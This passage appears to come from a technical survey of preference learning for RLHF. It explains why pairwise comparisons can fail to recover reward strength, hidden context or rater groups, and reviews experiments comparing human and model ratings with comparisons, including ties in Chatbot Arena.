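The second row depends on the exact form of the noise, which developers can rarely check. Whitfill and Slocum compare two corrections, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the formula would assign the two improvements about the same size. How often raters choose the better response shows how reliably they recognise it, which may have little to do with how much better it is.

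Large gaps in reward are also hard to measure from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, at a gap of 10, the weaker response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons would almost certainly look the same at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 15. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that under this model, the amount of data needed for its performance guarantee, and for several earlier ones, can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. It suggests asking people to compare single actions instead of long sequences, because the differences in value tend to be smaller.

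Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine what near-certain preferences do to the model's other predictions. Suppose that A beats D 99 per cent of the time and B beats D 98 per cent of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats B with odds of about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent of the time. Now suppose that training gets the first figure slightly wrong:

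| Learned chance that A beats D | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

An error of one percentage point can turn a clear preference into an even split or a near-certainty. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96 per cent for the near-certainty, but their formula gives 99.5.) They prove that the same problem affects any smooth model in which the chance of winning depends only on the score difference and rises from 0 to 1 as that difference grows. Real datasets don't provide the exact frequencies that would prevent these errors.

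Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers can't recover strength of preference from most datasets, because these contain only one comparison for each pair. But a reward model can partly get around this by pooling similar pairs. If it is trained on a hundred pairs that each contain a kind and a blunt response to somebody's first story, and the kind one wins 73 times, it can learn a reward gap of about 1.

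The 73% figure is now a frequency across many prompts and raters. It could come from raters who all slightly prefer kindness and often waver, or from a group in which 73% strongly prefer it and 27% strongly dislike it. The formula gives a gap of 1 in both cases.

### Differences that the data don't record

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which comparison frequencies favour the wrong option. A steady response is always worth 1 to the rater. An uneven response is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but in the other 60 per cent the rater overlooks its merits and values it at 0. The steady response wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though its mean value is 1 and the uneven response's is 4.

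Neither more comparisons nor any method of analysing them can show which response has the higher mean. If the uneven response were worth 2 instead of 10 in the good cases, its mean would be 0.8, lower than the steady response's. The steady response would still win exactly 60 per cent of the time, so the same comparisons fit either value.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of the options' mean values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

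Their main example is a chatbot that advises college applicants and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose, using invented values, that 80 per cent of users come from richer families and lose 1 from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant then has a mean value of 1.2, but a response that does so loses 80 per cent of comparisons with one that leaves it out and is worth 0. Bradley–Terry scores the response that mentions it 1.39 lower, so RLHF would teach the chatbot not to mention the grant. If the data recorded each user's income, the reward model could learn both groups' preferences.

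Comparisons do recover the order of the means when the hidden context affects every response in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each response's value varies around its mean independently of the others and with the same distribution, and that small differences between responses are possible. The steady and uneven responses don't share a distribution, because the steady response's value never varies while the uneven response's value varies widely.

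They also show that when the condition fails, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, provided every pair is compared equally often and the model can assign any scores. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. The rankings match because the best-fitting model correctly predicts each response's total number of wins. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against each opponent, so it must also have more wins in total.

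This makes the order of two responses depend on which others were in the data. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters hold A ≻ B ≻ D and 40 per cent hold B ≻ D ≻ A. A majority prefers A to B, so A would get the higher score if the data contained only those two responses. With D included, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, because B always beats D. Bradley–Terry therefore puts B ahead of A by about 0.3. The Borda count also gives raters an incentive to lie, since someone who wants A to finish first can improve its chances by claiming to prefer D to B.

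To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's early data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. When they used the range-predicting model and scored each response near the bottom of its range, the rate was 13.4 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

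But comparisons alone don't determine these ranges. The method assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, and its estimates of the spread may be wrong if they don't.

### Separating groups of raters

Developers may want a separate reward model for each group of raters instead of one that averages them. Comparisons can fail to show which preferences belong together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with two equal groups and four responses:

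| Possibility | One half of raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C |
| 2 | A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |

In both cases, half the raters prefer the blunt response A to the kind response B, half prefer the mockery C to the bland advice D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Comparing any two responses, or ranking any three, therefore gives the same results in both cases. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

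*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that if each of k groups follows its own Plackett–Luce model, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items can't always identify the groups. Two groups therefore need at least four items, and four are enough. Three groups need at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that identifying the groups doesn't always require complete rankings. With two groups and four or more items, every rater's top three is enough, as is their top two together with separate comparisons of pairs.

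These limits concern the worst case. Zhao, Piech and Xia also prove that rankings of enough items identify all but a negligible set of mixtures, even when the number of groups is above the worst-case limit. With eight items, for example, some mixtures of five groups can't be identified, but almost all mixtures of up to six groups can.

The problem is also less severe if the data identify who made each judgement. If the same rater compares A with B and then C with D, the two answers show whether those preferences occur together in one person. Standard preference records lose this information because they don't identify the rater.

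Li and colleagues try to solve the problem by lengthening the rankings. A language model writes extra responses, and their method places these below all the responses that people ranked, without ordering the extra ones. They prove that k groups become identifiable if there are at least k extra responses, people ranked at least two, and the extra responses all have different scores within each group. But the proof assumes data in which any response could rank first, whereas the method always puts the extra ones at the bottom. This placement is a guess about quality and is the same for every group, so it adds no evidence about how the groups differ. The guess is often reasonable, since more than 81 per cent of the extra responses scored below the original ones in their test. In their experiments, the method sorted rankings into groups more accurately than a mixture of Bradley–Terry models did,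 but this doesn't show that the extra responses supplied the missing information.

### Choosing between whole models

Even if all raters agree, comparisons may not be enough to choose the best language model. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models answering three prompts, one of them a medical question. The accurate model fixes a dangerous error in the medical answer, an improvement worth 100. The polished model has slightly better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 each. The polished model wins two of the three comparisons, although the accurate model is worth far more in total.

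Their theorem shows that no algorithm that receives only records of which response was better can choose the most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every preference over them. Feasible models are those that the network can represent and that are close enough to the starting model. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on one of the prompts. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second, so they prefer different models, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparison data are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both and must be wrong for one of them. Choices between gambles wouldn't help if each gamble involved responses to a single prompt, because the two developers can agree on those as well.

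A matching theorem shows that a different kind of judgement is enough. Raters state their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to replace the worse response with the better one. Whitfill and Slocum fit a reward function by minimising the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

where w is the amount a rater would pay to move from y to y′. If the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, the fitted reward matches the true one apart from a constant for each prompt. The feasible model with the highest total reward is then the one the developer most prefers. Like choices between gambles, these judgements are relative but carry cardinal information, and they still don't show whether all the responses to a prompt are bad.

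Both theorems assume that the developer can rank all models and follows the rules of expected utility. A model's value is then the sum of its expected rewards on each prompt. These assumptions exclude a developer who refuses to weigh accuracy against kindness, and one who would accept either of two writing styles but wants the same style on every prompt. The positive theorem also assumes that raters report their values accurately and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have already spent.

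The negative theorem doesn't apply if some feasible model gives the best response to every prompt. That model is the best choice whichever prompts matter most, and comparisons are enough to find it. Comparisons may not be enough if training only improves the response to every prompt. Suppose one update improves the medical answer by 100 and a spelling answer by 0.1, while another improves them by 1 and 0.2. Both are better than the starting model on both prompts, but choosing between them requires knowing the size of the gains.

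RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model creates a similar difficulty on every prompt. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and the penalty's weight, β, is 1. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, the best model under the penalty writes it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99 per cent of the time. If we know only which response is better, we know the direction of the change but not its size. So the theorem applies to ordinary RLHF unless we can infer the reward gaps from choice frequencies.

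It is harder to establish whether training involves serious conflicts between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27 of them while the average loss fell. This suggests that training raises the loss on some prompts to lower it on others, but another model might have lowered it on all of them.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures how much a developer could lose. It treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies learned before RLHF and a rule for choosing one for each question. RLHF can change only the rule. The model can't recognise exactly which strategy is best for each question, because questions far outnumber both its strategies and its ways of representing them.

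A small example shows why this matters. The utilities here are chosen to fit a pattern in their paper, and the names of the strategies are new:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If the model can't tell the questions apart and must use one strategy for all three, the careful strategy is best. But the quick strategy beats it on two of the three questions and has the highest Borda count, so ordinary RLHF would choose quick. If careful were worth only 0.1 on each question, every comparison would come out the same way, but quick would be the best strategy. A model that could tell the questions apart would avoid the problem by using the unusual strategy on question 3 and the quick one on the others, for a total of 3.

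Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any starting model and any algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons, there are utilities for which the best achievable average utility is larger than the algorithm's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even if the utilities of all strategies add up to 1 on each question, so putting every question on a common scale doesn't solve the problem.

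Even noisy comparisons don't always show how much a question matters. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance of winning depends on differences in utility, but another version makes it proportional to utility itself. A response worth 2 then beats one worth 1 two thirds of the time, and so does a response worth 200 against one worth 100. Win frequencies therefore reveal only the ratios of utilities within a question. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that the possible loss in this version can grow in proportion to the number of strategies. The bound is larger than in the error-free case because the utilities no longer have to add up to 1 on each question.

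These results show only what can happen when utilities are unfavourable. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that such utilities are likely in reasoning tasks, because a careful strategy such as backtracking (going back to check and correct earlier steps) helps on hard questions but wastes time on easy ones. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between two correct answers to the same question, it usually preferred the one without backtracking. The test used only 50 questions and no human raters, but the result fits the pattern in the table.

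A few numeric judgements could greatly reduce the possible loss. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that a voting rule can use such judgements to keep the loss within a fixed factor, however many candidates there are. The number of judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The result assumes that the judgements measure utility accurately.

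### Ratings and the need for a shared scale

If raters report their true values, the steady response from the earlier example always receives a 1, while the uneven response receives a 10 in 40 per cent of cases and a 0 in the rest. A reward model trained with squared error learns the means, 1 and 4, and ranks the two correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for hidden context in general. The constant for each prompt can also be recovered from numeric ratings, which makes it possible to tell when every response to a prompt is bad.

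Binary ratings provide less information. If raters give a thumbs up to anything worth at least 0.5, the steady response gets one every time and the uneven response only 40 per cent of the time, which is as misleading as the comparisons were. With a cut-off of 5, the uneven response would score higher.

All of this requires raters to use the same scale. Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, and a strict rater gives every response 2 points less than it is worth. If the strict rater judges only A and an accurate rater judges only B, the ratings are 1 and 2, and B appears better. If both raters judge both responses, the mean ratings are 2 and 1, and the order is correct. Within-prompt comparisons avoid this problem because a rater's strictness affects both responses equally.

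Differences in the range of numbers that people use are harder to correct. Suppose one rater scores A 1 point above B, and another scores B 2 points above A. The second rater may feel twice as strongly, or may feel no more strongly and use a wider range of numbers. Their ratings would be the same in either case, so the ratings alone can't show whether B should have the higher average.

Developers can divide each rater's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Whitfill and Slocum do this with the amounts that raters say they would pay, and justify it with their theorem that multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number changes nothing. But dividing each rater's amounts by a different number can change how much one prompt counts relative to another. The method works if the raters share the same underlying values and receive similar mixes of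 prompts, since any difference in spread then comes from how they use the scale. If some raters care more than others, the method removes the differences in strength that the scores were supposed to measure.

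## Experiments that ask raters for both ratings and comparisons

Comparisons don't require a shared scale, but this helps only if people compare well. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed comparison as a way to measure qualities that can't be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the method assumes that people are more reliable when they compare two items than when they judge each alone.

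Another psychologist, Donald Laming, argued that every judgement compares one thing with another, and Stewart, Brown and Chater made a similar case in "Absolute identification by relative judgment" (2005). On this view, a rater who has just read the mocking response C may give the bland response D a higher grade than a rater who has just read A would. The grade then reflects a comparison that the dataset doesn't record.

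Thurstone's assumption is now common in AI evaluation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for example, cites earlier work for the claim that comparing often raises agreement between raters because it simplifies their task. But speed, agreement and accuracy each need their own evidence, because raters can answer quickly or agree with one another and still be wrong. Most of the experiments below also had different people do the ratings and the comparisons, so their results mix the effect of the form with ordinary differences between raters.

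### Accuracy when the right answer is known

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned to one of two versions. One version asked for a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The other showed the items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. To make the results comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons of consecutive items and counted a tie as half an error.

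| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
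| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "errors" on those tasks means how often people disagreed. Comparisons produced fewer errors than ratings on every task. The advantage was largest for distances, where the numbers people gave ordered the pairs hardly better than chance. It was only two percentage points for taglines, the task that most resembles judging a chatbot's writing.

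Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that people don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads and then checking which score is higher. If they did, asking only for scores would lose nothing, since anyone could work out the comparison from the scores.

Fewer errors per answer still don't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison has only two possible results and a score from 0 to 100 has many. Suppose that there are d items and n judgements, spread evenly. If every rating equals the true score plus bell-curve noise with variance σ_c², each item receives n/d ratings, and the expected squared error of their mean is

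$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons that follow Thurstone's model with noise variance σ_o², Shah and colleagues prove that the smallest error any method can guarantee lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here κ is the chance that an item at the top of the range beats one at the bottom, multiplied by the chance that it loses. The errors from ratings and comparisons grow at the same rate with the number of items and shrink at the same rate with the number of judgements. The better choice therefore depends on the noise and the range of scores, not on the size of the project.

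The theorem leaves a wide gap in which either form could be better. If the top item beats the bottom one 90 per cent of the time, κ is 0.09, and comparisons are certain to be better only if their noise variance is less than about 1/600 that of ratings. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise in a small trial on items whose true values are known. Developers could do that for distances between cities, but not for the quality of advice about a short story.

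The researchers also estimated the true values in three tasks from five randomly chosen people per version, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three. Their rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.55 for distances, 0.51 for notes and 0.28 for spelling mistakes, against 0.09, 0.30 and 0.13 for ratings. Comparisons estimated the values themselves clearly better only for distances, with a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33. The two forms did equally well for spelling mistakes, and the difference for notes was small relative to the variation between repetitions. The researchers also rescaled all estimates to run from −1 to 1, which removed an advantage of ratings, since ratings can show the overall level of the items and comparisons can't.

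The error also depends on which pairs raters compare. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer treatment of the same problem, doubling the number of items quadruples the total squared error if raters compare every pair equally often. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error grows at least eightfold. Asking raters to pick the best of a few items instead of two changes the error only by a constant factor.

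### Whether a second group would give the same result

When there are no known correct answers, researchers often check whether new judgements reproduce the result. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, did this with workers' judgements of how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In the rating version, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4.

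The other version used best–worst scaling, in which a worker sees four items and picks the best and the worst. For the four responses to the short story, choosing A as best and C as worst orders five of the six pairs, all but B and D. Ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so both versions had about 64,000 annotations. A term's score was the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

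Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each version's annotations into random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two resulting rankings:

| Terms | Number | Best–worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negative word such as "not" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Those with a negative meaning | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
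| Those with a positive meaning | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Whether raters gave ratings or comparisons made little difference for single words. But for positive phrases such as "nothing wrong", scores from one half of the ratings hardly predicted scores from the other half. The ratings of these phrases were also unrelated to the comparisons, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with 0.93 for all terms. A chatbot's response is more complicated than "nothing wrong", which is some reason to expect comparisons to be more repeatable for chatbot responses too. However, the experiment only tested phrases of a few words, and comparing four long responses strains memory much more.

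Workers also contradicted their own ratings. When they rated 180 terms a second time, 37 per cent of their new ratings differed from the old ones, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes became more common as the interval between ratings grew from minutes to days. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report no such test of best–worst choices, so this result doesn't establish whether those choices are more consistent than ratings.

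### Agreement between raters

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts one at a time. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger. The table gives Kendall's W, which measures how closely raters agree on the ranking of the systems that wrote the texts, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

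| Texts | Raters (ratings, preferences) | Quality | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | 10, 10 | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| | | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | 22, 22 | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| | | Readability | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | 8, 28 | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| | | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 |

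Comparing texts instead of rating them raised agreement about clarity every time, but made almost no difference to agreement about fluency. Perhaps people notice clumsy English at once but need a second text to see that the first is unclear. On the Wikipedia texts, individual raters were also more consistent with themselves about clarity when they compared (0.69, against 0.53 for ratings), while their consistency about fluency was roughly the same either way.

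Belz and Kow also report that preferences usually showed more statistically significant differences between systems than ratings did. For the clarity of the descriptions, preferences showed 19 of a possible 28 differences and ratings showed 7. But the preference experiment had 3.5 times as many trials, and more trials reveal more differences. In the Wikipedia experiments, which had 300 trials each, preferences showed more differences in clarity (26 against 19) but fewer in fluency (24 against 27). Belz and Kow suggest that the fluency result may be partly due to the design, in which people compared each system's text only with the human original.

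When raters scored descriptions of furniture and faces by placing a pointer on a bar with no numbers, their scores varied more from rater to rater than from system to system. Yet they agreed fairly well about which systems were more fluent, so much of the variation came from how they used the bar rather than from differences in taste. In the preference version of the experiment, differences between raters nearly disappeared.

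Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because a rater's generosity cancels out of a comparison. The test also used each rater's average, so it would not detect a rater who moved the slider twice as far as everyone else in both directions. In a later set of six experiments, *Discrete vs. continuous rating scales for language evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow found that continuous scales work for judging generated language and have advantages over fixed grades, so the slider itself is not necessarily the problem.

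Recent studies of AI outputs don't support a general rule that comparisons produce high agreement between raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.967. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged which dialogue in each of 175 pairs was more satisfying. They agreed on only 47.4 per cent of the pairs, or 65.1 per cent of those where neither called a tie.

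Raters agreed more often in other comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs on four specified points, and all three gave the same answer for 70. Agreement may therefore depend more on the task, and how clearly the instructions define it, than on whether raters give ratings or comparisons.

None of these three studies collected both ratings and comparisons of the same items, and a correlation can't be compared directly with a percentage of matching choices. *Frankentext* (2025) collected both for AI-written stories; raters judged 30 single stories and 20 pairs. But it measured agreement differently for each, so the figures don't show whether raters agreed more on ratings or on comparisons.

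### Time and cost

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, participants finished every task sooner when they compared items than when they scored them. But those times are for whole tasks, and each comparison covers two items. If each item appeared in exactly one pair, participants made five comparisons for the ten photographs, at about 6 seconds each, against 7 seconds for each age estimate. On the same assumption, comparing saved a lot of time per answer only for distances and spelling mistakes, where scoring involves calculating or counting. For taglines, comparing took longer, at about 50 seconds per answer against 34 for scoring.

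Comparing every pair of items also takes many more answers than rating each item. Belz and Kow had 11 sources of weather forecasts, which make 55 pairs, so they ran 1,210 trials instead of 484. They say people compare far more quickly than they rate, but that including every pair still raises the cost.

Best–worst scaling appears to solve this. With about three annotations per term, it matched the reliability of ten ratings per term. But each annotation requires a worker to read four terms and make two choices, so each term needs twelve readings instead of ten. This hardly matters for single words, but if the items were long responses, reading would be most of the work and the saving could vanish. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort, and they point out that rating isn't simple either. A person who rates "good" must score it above "okay" and below "great" without seeing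 either word.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* estimates that ranking two translations of a text side by side costs about a third less than marking the errors in each one separately. However, a ranking doesn't show where the errors are.

### When ratings and comparisons name different winners

Even if both forms were equally reliable, they might not give the same answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated the responses singly from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the pairs and chose the better response or "equal". Four workers judged every item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked these against the direct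 ones:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6 per cent of pairs, and the paper describes the rest as inconsistent. In most of those, however, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. The two forms produced opposite winners for 14.2 per cent of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

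Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, 41 per cent against 31. This is partly because about 80 per cent of the responses scored above 4, and workers often gave a perfect 7, which left little room to separate good responses. Rounding may also have added ties, because the researchers rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement between raters, so averages of 4.33 and 3.67 both became 4.

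It's also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the form. The paper reports that a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1 per cent agreement between ratings and comparisons, so changing the form produced no more disagreement than changing the worker.

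This means that the figure of 59 per cent can't be read as the effect of the form alone. The form may still have an effect, because the table compares one combined judgement with another, and combined judgements should be steadier than a single worker's.

Bansal, Dang and Grover had other workers rate both responses side by side. These ratings conflicted with the single ratings for 58 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the comparisons did. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter more than whether people answer with a number or a choice. But this effect is hard to separate from ordinary disagreement without knowing how often two groups of single ratings would conflict.

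GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs of responses using both ratings and comparisons. Its two judgments were inconsistent for 58 per cent of pairs and named opposite winners for 9 per cent. Differences between people can't explain this, but the order of the responses explains some of it. When the researchers showed the model each pair in both orders, its choice changed for 47 per cent of pairs, which they recorded as "equal".

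To explain why ratings and comparisons conflict, the paper looks at what raters pay attention to. In one example, raters who compared two responses preferred the dense one to the dull one, while raters who scored responses singly marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions. The paper's summary describes the opposite tendency, in which raters reward density when rating and accuracy when comparing. The examples show that people can apply different standards in the two forms, but not that either form favours one standard in general. The conflicting pairs also tended to have closer ratings, and a small shift in attention is enough to reverse a preference when the ratings are close.

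The form of the question can also change the apparent ranking of AI systems. Bansal, Dang and Grover trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses by Alpaca-7B to 553 new prompts. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model, in both forms. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of an unselected response:

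| Selected with a reward model trained on | Gain when people compare | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The system trained on comparisons led clearly, by about six points, when people compared responses, but trailed by 0.7 points when they rated them, which is effectively a tie on 553 prompts. A developer who tests a chatbot only with the form of feedback used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

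### Model raters

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open language models as judges and found that changes in style affected their ratings less often than their comparisons. They first recorded which of two responses to a question each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. Comparisons switched to favour the rewritten response in about 35 per cent of cases, while the order of scores on a 1 to 7 scale switched in only about 9 per cent.

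A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since style can be part of quality. In a second test, the judges were therefore told to consider only whether a response followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check. When both responses followed all three, the judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time. When comparing them, the judges answered "tie" only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although that option was available.

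A judge that gave every response the same score would also pass that test, so Tripathi and colleagues included responses that broke one or more of the instructions. Scores and comparisons both usually identified the better response. When the worse response had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate.

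A judge's ranking of two responses can also depend on what other responses are shown. In a separate test, two Llama 3 models ranked three responses. Replacing one of the three reversed the order of the other two in 7.1 per cent of cases for the larger model and 10.5 per cent for the smaller. These figures rose to 13.5 and 17.0 per cent when the replaced response was listed first instead of last.

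These results don't settle the question for people, because model judges don't have the main weaknesses of human raters. A model can score each response in a fresh session, without fatigue or memory of the previous one, and all the scores come from one rater. In a team of workers, each person uses their own scale, which drifts over hours and days. People also call ties more readily. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human raters did so in 22 per cent of their judgements, and the two model judges in 0.6 and 7.4 per cent of pairs. A confident tone may sway people too, but Tripathi and colleagues had no human raters, so they couldn't test whether comparing responses makes people more vulnerable to it. Their model judges were released in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

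### Format effects and a rater's real view

Asking raters to both rate and compare the same items can show that the form of the question changes their answers. To measure this change, an experiment also needs to ask people twice in the same form, because they contradict themselves and one another even when the question stays the same. It should also give each person both forms in random order, with enough time between them to forget their first answers.

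Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether ratings or comparisons are closer to what a person really thinks. Shah and colleagues could check their participants' answers against a map, but nothing similar exists for preferences. Reliability can't replace such a check, because raters who always chose the longer response would agree with one another and repeat their choices perfectly, whatever they thought of the content.

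A rater might give the kind response B a 6 and the blunt response A a 5 on separate days, but prefer A when seeing them together. Either of two explanations fits these answers. Reading A may have shown the rater that B avoids mentioning the problem with the story's ending, in which case the comparison corrected the rating. Or the contrast may have made accuracy seem more important to the rater than it would to the story's writer, who will read only one response.

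## Tests for ties, cycles, disagreement and change in human judgements

Training on comparisons works best if raters always prefer one of the two responses, share a standard, never contradict themselves and would give the same answers a week later. Researchers have tested all of these conditions and found that raters often don't meet them. But random error can look like almost any of these failures, so simply counting ties, cycles or disagreements can be misleading.

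### Ties and forced choices

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one or a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) counted the ties for every pair of models with at least 200 votes for one model or the other. The median pair had a tie rate of 11.4 per cent, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9 per cent. The median was 21.1 per cent among pairs in which the two models won almost equally often.

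How an analyst counts ties can change the result. Suppose one model wins 45 votes, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 56 per cent if the analyst drops the ties and 55 per cent if each tie counts as half a win. If each tie counts as a loss, its win rate is 45 per cent and it seems to be the worse model. In the Arena data, including ties shrank the smallest leads further, so studies that drop ties overstate how easily people can tell two similar models apart.

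Many raters cannot record a tie. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that guidelines for raters typically excluded ties, and suggested that this had made the recorded preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model more closely. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) studied the effect of excluding ties using simulated data, assuming that raters who see no difference pick at random. A reward model trained on these choices gave inaccurate estimates of preference strength.

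In the Rao–Kupper example from the earlier table of tie models, A's score is 1 point above B's, A wins 58 per cent of comparisons, and 27 per cent are ties. If raters settle the ties by tossing a coin, A's share rises to 71 per cent, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.9. Forced choice therefore makes the preference look slightly weaker than it is, whereas discarding the ties inflates the gap to 1.3.

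In a forced-choice comparison, raters who see no difference in quality between two responses may not choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer one, the data will show a preference for length that none of them holds, and collecting more data won't remove it.

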